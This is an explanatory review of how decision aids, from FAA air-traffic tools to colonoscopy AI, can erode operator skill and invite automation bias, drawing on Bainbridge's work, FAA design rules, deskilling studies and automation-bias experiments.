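# Designing decision aids that keep people skilled and motivated

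## What decision aids are and why the operator's skill matters

A decision aid is a system that supports a person's decision with information, options or a recommendation. The person, called the operator, makes the decision and is responsible for it. Air traffic managers use aids that propose routes around bad weather, doctors use aids that suggest a diagnosis, and programmers use AI assistants that propose code. The term "operator" is common in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants, but it applies equally to pilots, doctors and programmers.

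Decision aids can make decisions faster and more accurate, but people build skill by making decisions, and an aid reduces the number they make by themselves. Sooner or later an aid fails, is absent or does not fit the case, and the operator needs that skill to decide or act alone, which is called a takeover. The operator also needs it to catch the wrong advice that a working aid sometimes gives. Three design rules are meant to keep operators capable: the aid gives advice only when the operator asks for it, its use does not become routine, and operators keep practising decisions without it.

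### Informing, recommending and acting

*Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom and Longo, 2003) compiles the design rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies to its own systems and equipment. Its chapter *Automation* distinguishes three kinds of system. Information automation gathers and combines data, for example by filtering it or attaching an estimate of confidence. Decision aids narrow the alternatives to a few or suggest one. Control automation carries out actions with some autonomy. The FAA therefore uses "decision aid" only for systems that recommend. The wider usage, which includes systems that only inform, suits the question of skill better, because combining data is part of the thinking an operator would otherwise do.

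There are many degrees between informing a user and acting for them. The chapter includes a ten-step scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. On the lowest step, the system offers no assistance. On the next three, it offers a complete set of alternatives, then a few, then one. On the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the user approves, and on the sixth, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. On the top four, the user learns of the action afterwards, if at all. Decision aids belong in the lower half, but when a user approves every suggestion without reading it, the system is in practice operating much higher on the scale.

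Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis built a fairly typical decision aid for an experiment in 2017. It proposed either one or three new routes for aircraft, based on each route's weather, congestion and effect on arrival times. Participants could accept a proposal or compare the routes themselves and pick their own. Zingale and Woroch (2019) describe the study in *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* and warn that such tools are typically not fully reliable, because they use weather predictions and other uncertain data.

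Aids also differ in what triggers their advice. An on-request aid gives advice only when the operator asks for it, while an unprompted aid gives it either in every case or when one of the aid's own rules calls for it. The FAA's definition of a decision aid covers both.

### The two duties left to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation leaves for people to do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but will still leave them every task that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which Bainbridge sorted into monitoring the automatic system and taking over (or calling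 someone more experienced) when it is not operating correctly.

Her control-room example of takeover is the simple job of moving a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and brings the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. If the experienced operator spends a long time watching an automatic controller do this job, the skill fades, particularly the sense of how large an adjustment to make and when. An operator who takes over when the controller fails may then set the process swinging. If a reading moves the wrong way, the operator will find it hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the last adjustment was a bad one. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong with the plant, so an operator whose skill has faded has to do a job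 that needs more skill than usual.

Some processes don't need a person ready to take over. Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. When a failure can run its course within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response has to be automatic. She concluded that a plant should not be built if that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Human takeover matters most when there is some time to think but no safe way to stop, as with an aircraft in flight.

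Bainbridge thought monitoring was in one respect impossible, though it looks like the easier duty. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so the operator needs an automatic alarm, and someone then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Her deeper objection was that nobody can check a computer's decisions step by step as it makes them, because it can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which results to accept.

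That objection is strongest for fast automatic control. A doctor with ten minutes to spare can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's history, and a programmer can read the proposed code. Even for these slower decisions, the person checking must be competent. Zingale and Woroch argue that in air traffic control, users with more skill and experience can evaluate a recommendation more critically and have more to draw on when they look for alternatives. The 2017 rerouting experiment could not test that claim, because all its participants were novices. It did show that participants relied more on the aid when a high workload made checking difficult, and that they performed worst when the aid was also unreliable. Under high workload, those who had learned in training when the aid was less reliable did better than those who had not. Automation bias is the tendency to use an aid's output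 in place of one's own search for evidence, which lets the aid's errors and omissions through.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge traced both problems to a lack of practice. People easily recall knowledge they use often but struggle to recall the rest. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through use and feedback on what worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is not enough. Operators need this knowledge most in unusual situations that written procedures don't cover, where they have to devise their own strategy.

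A newly automated plant can therefore look safer than it is. In Bainbridge's day, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, and there was some concern that the plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, because an aid has replaced the practice that kept it up. The next generation's problem is different, because they never had the skill.

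Operators in manual control also keep a mental picture of what the process is doing, what it will probably do next, and what they have decided to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no such picture, however skilled they are, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more. Practice does not solve this problem, which limits what the rule about practising can achieve.

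Most of Bainbridge's argument concerns systems that act, but she briefly extended it to systems that advise, and that part matters most for decision aids. A computer can advise an operator about the causes of a problem, its relative importance, the actions available and how to carry them out. Someone who follows such advice, she wrote, will react more slowly and less fluently than someone who works out the sequence of actions alone, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". The operator practises carrying out decisions but not reaching them. She had a similar worry about displays, because research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have processed it for meaning. A display clear enough to take in without thinking might therefore teach the operator less about the plant.

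Bainbridge presented the point about displays as speculation and cited no experiment for the point about advice. Both are plausible inferences from how skill and memory generally work. How much skill people lose by using an aid is an empirical question that her paper does not settle.

If the argument is right, the problem gets worse as automation becomes more successful. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it, while those whose plant almost never requires intervention get none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

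Bainbridge also criticised a common method for dividing work between people and machines. Engineers used a "Fitts list", named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, which sets out what each does better, and gave each task to whichever was better at it. The method treats the operator's abilities as fixed, so choices that are reasonable one task at a time can leave the operator less able to do the tasks that remain. Suppose a machine diagnoses common faults slightly better than a person does. The designer assigns those faults to the machine, and the operator stops diagnosing them. The rare faults left to the operator then become harder, because the operator no longer has the common ones to learn from. Bainbridge objected that the method leaves out how to keep the operator effective "by supporting his skills and motivation".

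She had reason to consider motivation alongside skill. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Skilled operators know they can take over if they must. For operators without that skill, she described the job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires.

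Bainbridge credited the criticism of the Fitts list to William Rouse and, before him, to Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, whose 1980 article "Flight-deck automation: promises and problems" is a forerunner of hers from aviation. She also drew on Wiener and Curry for two points that bear on catching errors: people who get too little feedback make mistakes in setting up and monitoring automatic equipment, and a machine whose performance declines gradually is harder to monitor than one that fails obviously.

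### Where the three design rules come from

No single author appears to have proposed the three design rules as a set. Each has a counterpart among the roughly 180 rules in the FAA's 2003 chapter, and the FAA credits each counterpart to different sources. The counterparts for advice on request and for avoiding routine use are next to each other in the section on decision aids, while the one for practice comes much earlier, among the general rules.

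The rule that an aid should act only when asked corresponds loosely to the FAA's rule 3.14.3, under which users should be able to determine when and how to use a decision aid. The FAA cites a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley for this rule. A user who switches an aid on in the morning and leaves it on all day has determined when to use it, but still gets advice without asking for it. The FAA also doesn't give skill as the reason for the rule. In a comment on a later rule, which lets users start an aid themselves, it explains that people's acceptance of automation depends on whether they feel in control.

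The closest text to the rule against routine use is 3.14.2, which the FAA takes from a 1998 aviation style guide. It lists situations in which designers should not provide a decision aid. These include decisions with an obvious solution, decisions where one option clearly dominates, and tasks at which people excel, such as adapting to something new. The FAA gives no reason for the list, but Bainbridge argues that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder, which is a good reason. Easy cases let operators practice with little effort. However, 3.14.2 is narrower than a ban on routine use, since an operator could obey it and still consult the aid on every case that is not obvious.

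The rule about practice is based on 3.1.20, which the FAA credits to the aviation researcher Charles Billings and to the National Research Council. It forbids systems so reliant on automation, or on "human skills degraded by automation use", that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency or operate the system manually. 3.1.20 uses "shall", which marks a requirement in standards, while the two rules on decision aids use "should". It specifies the result but not the method. Elsewhere in the chapter, 3.7.12 recommends periods of manual control during long stretches of automation, and 3.10.4 recommends backup training in any task that automation has replaced.

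Reading 3.14.3 as a general instruction to wait for a request would conflict with much of the same chapter. Under 3.14.26, decision aids should automatically notify the user of meaningful patterns or events, such as a predicted problem. Under 3.7.9, systems should be able to monitor what users do and warn them of errors. The latter describes a background checker, an aid that watches the operator's decision unprompted and warns only when it finds a likely error.

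Rule 3.13.3 covers adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and system as demands change. Under this rule, the system should start helping once the user is ignoring a critical amount of information, even if the user hasn't asked for help. The FAA reasons that tired or overloaded people may not recognise when they need help, and that by the time they do, their performance may already have suffered.

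There is some reason for caution about relying on operators to request help, mostly because the evidence on how people behave under load is inconsistent. In the 2017 rerouting study, people relied more on the aid when their workload was higher. But Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let the computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light, and stepped in to override it much more often when loads were heavy. A designer who counts on operators to ask for help when they most need it is assuming the first pattern holds. Unprompted help also poses a problem, which the chapter does not resolve. Under rule 3.13.1, automation should give the most help when workload is highest, but under rule 3.1.13 it should avoid interrupting people at those times.

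### What later editions kept

The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) was the first major revision since 2003. The reasons given in its foreword mainly concern format: a new layout, new numbering, and a limit of one "should" or "shall" per requirement. In August 2026, the FAA's web page for the standard still listed this version (Ahlstrom, 2016) as the reference.

A more thorough rewrite of the automation section exists only as a proposal. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) drafted it at a US Department of Transportation research centre in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*. They listed the 2016 rules beside their own so that readers could follow each one.

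| Rule in the 2003 edition | 2016 edition | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Users determine when and how to use an aid (3.14.3) | Kept | Kept |
| No aid where the solution is obvious (3.14.2) | Kept | Kept |
| Automatic notice of meaningful events (3.14.26) | Kept | Kept |
| Help starts when the user ignores critical information (3.13.3) | Kept | Moved to future guidance on human-automation teaming |
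| Periods of manual control (3.7.12) | Kept | Moved to a separate standard on engineering practice |
| Backup training (3.10.4) | Kept | Moved to future guidance on training |
| People can still recover if automation fails (3.1.20) | Kept, without the words on degraded skills | No counterpart |

The rules on when to use an aid and when to alert the user stayed the same in both revisions, but the 2016 edition dropped the reference to skills that automation has degraded. Its foreword does not explain why. Under the shorter rule, a system can pass if its operators could take over on the day it opened, whereas the older wording drew attention to how years of use affect their skills.

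Cardosi and colleagues would remove the rule, and they also weakened a neighbouring one. The 2003 and 2016 editions allow automation only where it improves performance without reducing human involvement, while the 2021 draft requires only that it improve performance by supporting users' tasks. They still warn in a comment that overreliance on automation can degrade skill in the long term. The draft also requires backup controls for critical functions, but these help only if the operator still knows how to use them.

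The same report reprints twenty guidelines that Mica Endsley, a researcher on human-automation interaction, published in 2017. They are closer than the FAA's rules to a single programme for keeping operators capable. Endsley advises designers to automate only where necessary, to support people's understanding of a situation rather than make decisions for them, and to include periods of manual control. She recommends automating the actions in routine tasks but is wary of automating the decisions behind them, so her advice does not contradict the rule against routine use. Her guidelines do not include making an aid wait until the operator asks for it.

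The older idea behind the Fitts list has outlasted the criticism. The 2003 and 2016 editions and the 2021 proposal all recommend automating only the functions that machines perform well and leaving to people those that people perform better.

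## How people lose decision skill when an aid decides

Bainbridge inferred from the way memory works that people who follow advice lose the ability to manage without it. This inference is hard to test because operators can perform badly after an aid is removed for reasons other than lost skill.

A doctor reading a scan without an aid searches the image, notices something odd, recalls which diseases could look like that, picks the most likely one, and later learns from a biopsy whether that diagnosis was right. An aid that marks suspicious areas takes over the searching, while one that names the disease takes over the recalling and choosing as well. The doctor stops practising whichever steps the aid performs, so two aids could weaken quite different skills.

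Disuse affects recall, as Bainbridge described, so the doctor may still know the name of a rare disease but not think of it when it matters. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more of a trained skill the longer they go without using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on cognitive offloading, which means handing part of one's thinking to an external tool. Offloading generally improves performance on the task at hand but weakens unaided memory and skill for whatever the person handed over. However, researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate parts of a famous 2011 report that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up.

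Bainbridge argued that people need practice with feedback to develop strategies for difficult cases. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that studying finished products is no substitute for attempting, failing and revising. An aid's recommendation is a finished product. If an operator accepts it and the outcome is bad, they learn that the aid was wrong but get no feedback on their own judgement, because they made none.

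An operator whose skills are intact can also fail a takeover for lack of an up-to-date picture of the situation. Someone who expects an aid to catch things may look less carefully, and may keep doing so for a while after the aid is switched off. A bad result on the first day without an aid could come from any of these causes. Watching how people recover is probably the best way to tell them apart, because attention and a picture of the situation can return quickly, whereas a lost skill should return only with practice.

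### Skills people lose and skills they never gain

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling from two other failures. "Never-skilling" means never acquiring the ability at all, as with Bainbridge's later generations of operators. "Mis-skilling" means acquiring a flawed ability that looks like real learning, which could happen when a student learns a fluent but wrong explanation from an AI system.

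Deskilling and never-skilling need different evidence. To show deskilling, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they start using an aid, whereas to show never-skilling, they have to compare learners who had the aid with learners who did not. Results from students are therefore weak evidence about experienced workers, and vice versa.

A missing skill is not always a problem. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, they don't need to, because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery. That worked out well only because the newer techniques improved enough. A designer can't count on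 such improvement in advance, and until it happens, someone still has to know how to open the abdomen.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

The best-known evidence on which skills fade comes from aviation. Margondai and colleagues treat a 2014 study of airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues as the standard account. Automation left the pilots' hand skills largely intact but did more damage to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. Arthur's earlier meta-analysis, which covered many kinds of task, had also found that thinking skills decay more than physical ones.

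This is a particular problem for decision aids because they usually take over decision-making, the skill that seems to fade faster, and leave the operator the physical part of the job. The pilot still flies the new route, and the doctor still holds the instrument.

However, many tools have taken over mental work without obvious harm. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. One plausible reason is that students with calculators still decide which sum to do, whereas drivers with satellite navigation no longer choose the route. The navigation result is only a correlation, and people with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more.

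Accountants provide a case closer to professional decisions. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who followed a group of accountants that had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is the kind of deskilling Bainbridge described, although the study covers only one group.

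### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence on present-day AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality. Several companies now sell software that marks possible growths on the live video, an unprompted aid that does part of the searching.

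Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an aid between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were part of a larger trial that randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without the aid. The researchers compared examinations done without the aid in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the aid arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

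The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the aid was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without the aid, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had thought there might be a small effect and had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected.

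Lack of practice is a poor explanation for such a quick fall. The doctors still did 648 examinations without the aid in the second period, not counting those from the settling-in phase, and their unaided practice dropped by less than a fifth. It would be surprising if a skill they had used for decades decayed within three months while they were still using it on about half of their patients.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they had to decide without AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a similar aid was running, and a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors could probably still search thoroughly but had lost some of the habit. Patients are no better off,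 since a doctor who has stopped looking misses the same growths as one who can't recognise them, but a habit may be easier to restore than a skill.

### How well the Polish result stands up

Patients examined after the change were more often men (45%, up from 38%) and slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62). Men have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. The change in age should have lowered it, because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in only 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for both made almost no difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the aid arrived. The researchers could not adjust properly for the reason for each examination, which was unknown for 35% of patients before the change and 40% after.

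On 1 January 2022 Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the aid. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study lists the suspension as a possible confounder and has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

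The examinations done with the aid make this worry more serious. In the second period, doctors using the aid found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had suggested that the aid would raise the rate by about eight percentage points. If the winter patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be low both with and without the aid, as they were. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the unaided examinations were worse than normal, so earlier trials that used such examinations for comparison may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. A centre that never received the aid could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study had none.

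The study also included only nineteen endoscopists, and the fall was uneven among them. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by twelve percentage points. The researchers accept that some of this could be regression to the mean, in which a group returns to its normal level after an unusually good few months, for no particular reason.

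Margondai and colleagues report another objection from the published criticism, that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, almost exactly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though the estimate was less precise. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, where the figure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any real loss was probably in the smaller and less dangerous growths.

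Other critics accepted the fall but proposed calling it "skill reallocation". Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) used the term in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the study. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They considered this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or misleading. Reallocation remains only a possibility, because the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, and an endoscopist working without the aid still had to watch every frame.

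In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also cited a 2016 aviation paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. But Casner found that hand skills mostly survive, and flying by hand is not a very good model for spotting adenomas.

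### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an aid, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger, a measure that Norway's national registry uses because it does not require laboratory results.

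| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the aid than before getting it. The inexperienced group's average detection rate fell only part of the way back, mostly because three of its weaker detectors did very few examinations in the last phase. After allowing for differences between individuals, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change).

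For the experienced group that ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. A smaller loss is still possible, since the bottom of the range would mean a fall from about 28% to 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once the aid is gone, which fits the idea that the change in Poland was in attention. The Norwegian trial could have missed a brief dip because it averaged each doctor's results over the whole last phase. Its measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish loss may have been mostly among small growths. The experienced doctors also gained so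 little from the aid that they may never have relied on it.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed an aid in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). As in Poland, aided and unaided examinations continued during the same period, so if mixed use were enough to damage unaided detection, it should have done so here. Unaided detection did not decline. It kept improving among doctors who had started with a rate of 25% or more and stayed about the same among the others.

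Over three years, people can get better at their job for other reasons, and Pedersen and colleagues note that this could hide a loss caused by the aid. The same problem affects their own inexperienced group, whose last phase came on average 17 months after the first. The Polish researchers chose short periods to avoid it, but a one-off event, such as the suspension of a screening programme, can distort a short comparison more. No study so far has avoided both problems, though the randomised crossover trial that Budzyń and colleagues recommend would come closer.

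The detection rate is also open to doubt as a measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors working without the aid found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the aid draws attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. This effect would occur while the aid is on, so it is not evidence of deskilling. But if the letter is correct, a steady detection rate could hide a change in what doctors find.

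### Whether people notice their own decline

In a 2024 paper, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues asked whether AI assistance speeds up skill decay and hinders skill development "without performers' awareness". Their case was theoretical, but it is worth taking seriously because people normally judge their competence by their results, and an operator's results stay good as long as the aid works.

The decline in the Polish study would have been hard for a doctor to notice, even on days without the aid. Each endoscopist did about 34 unaided examinations in the second period. At the old detection rate, they would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients, and at the new rate in between seven and eight. A drop of two patients in three months could easily be chance, and nothing alerts a doctor at the time to a missed growth. To see the decline, someone would have to count results across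 many doctors, as the researchers did.

Experiments on how people judge their own performance suggest the same, although most involve learners. Tsim and colleagues cite recent work in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. In another study they cite, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. People also misjudge their performance without AI. In a 2019 study using simulated patients, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done.

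None of these experiments followed people while a skill faded, so they suggest that unnoticed decline is likely but don't demonstrate it. Surveys can't settle the matter either, because doctors can worry about deskilling in their profession, or in the future, without knowing whether their own detection rate has fallen. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, about 37% of endoscopists agreed that AI brings dependence or deskilling, and 26% disagreed. In a survey that Lenharo reports, 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

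### Experts and learners

There is little direct evidence that AI causes deskilling in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for such evidence in medicine and found only the Polish study. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss from a few months of part-time use look unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about Bainbridge's worst case, an operator who goes for years without making the decision, because the doctors in all three colonoscopy studies either kept working unaided on some patients or went back to doing so. The accountants, who did forget, were closer to that case.

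For learners, the results seem to depend on what the aid does. Training with an aid for a while neither helped nor harmed the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists much. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with a similar aid later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six people. Systems that produce the whole answer seem worse for learners. Richardson and colleagues cite research in which students with unrestricted access to a generative AI tool did better with it, but worse without it, than students who never had access. Software engineers who used an AI assistant for a coding task also scored lower on a later quiz about the task.

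A mark on a video may work a little like a teacher pointing at the screen, since the learner still has to look at the growth and decide what it is, while a finished answer leaves much less to do. That would explain the pattern, though nobody has compared the two kinds of aid directly on the same learners. Experienced people can be learners too. The software engineers were working professionals, but they had no existing skill in the quiz material to lose, and instead failed to pick up a new one.

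## Why routine advice goes unchecked

An operator who has kept their skills can still pass on an aid's mistakes by not checking for them. If an aid advises on every case and is nearly always right, checking its advice takes effort every time and almost never changes the decision. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a feedback loop. Good advice builds trust, so the operator checks a little less. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator learns that less checking is enough and cuts back further. Catching the aid in a mistake has the opposite effect, but a very good aid makes few mistakes to catch.

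### Omission, commission and complacency

Unchecked aids lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when prescribing software gives no warning about a dangerous dose and the doctor doesn't notice the dose. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the software warns of a danger that doesn't exist and the doctor drops a drug the patient needs.

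The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early work on these errors, attributed both to automation bias. Complacency, an older and overlapping idea, means paying little attention to a system that the operator trusts. It can go on for years without harm as long as the system works, whereas automation bias shows up in the operator's decisions. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without reading it is both complacent and biased, while one who reads the contrary evidence and still sides with the aid is biased but not complacent.

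In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. They had studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. It reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other readers' errors, and the harm could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted it. They suggest several possible explanations. One is that false marks take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Another is that a reader who would normally recall a patient over a faint, doubtful feature may wait to see whether the software marks it, and decide against a recall if it doesn't. Neither requires much trust in the software. Alberdi and colleagues also cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators knowingly depend on imperfect aids to save their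 attention for other tasks.

### The founding experiments

To show that an aid causes misses, a researcher has to compare how people handle the same events with and without it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also responding to gauges that went into the red and to waypoints on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and the map were always correct.

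Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. Of the six wrong instructions the aid gave, students followed an average of 3.92, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They relied on the aid this much even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

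In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three made no difference to either kind of error: adding a second person, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. A reminder that appears every time may well become as routine as the advice. Omissions are also harder to prevent with training or reminders, because there is no advice on the screen to verify.

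In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

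The experiment compared constant with variable reliability, so it suggests that people relax when a system behaves predictably. It is often taken as evidence for a slightly different claim, that people stop watching very reliable systems. Workload also mattered. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability had no effect. That fits Wickens and Dixon's view that operators ration their attention. The result does little to weaken Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for long, because each session lasted only half an hour.

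### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues examined what people do when they fail to catch wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to find the cause of each fault. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student approved. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed it, although the researchers had told them to check. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

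The rate of this error did not differ significantly with how much the aid did. It was 43% when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it gave a list of actions and 36% when it also acted. However, students using the aid that acted skipped more of the checks for the most complex faults, mainly checks that required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than on earlier ones that agreed with the aid, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

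In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the aid. Five of those had opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the real flow was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A system that makes operators open the raw data before they accept advice would therefore record many checks in which the operator had not taken in the data.

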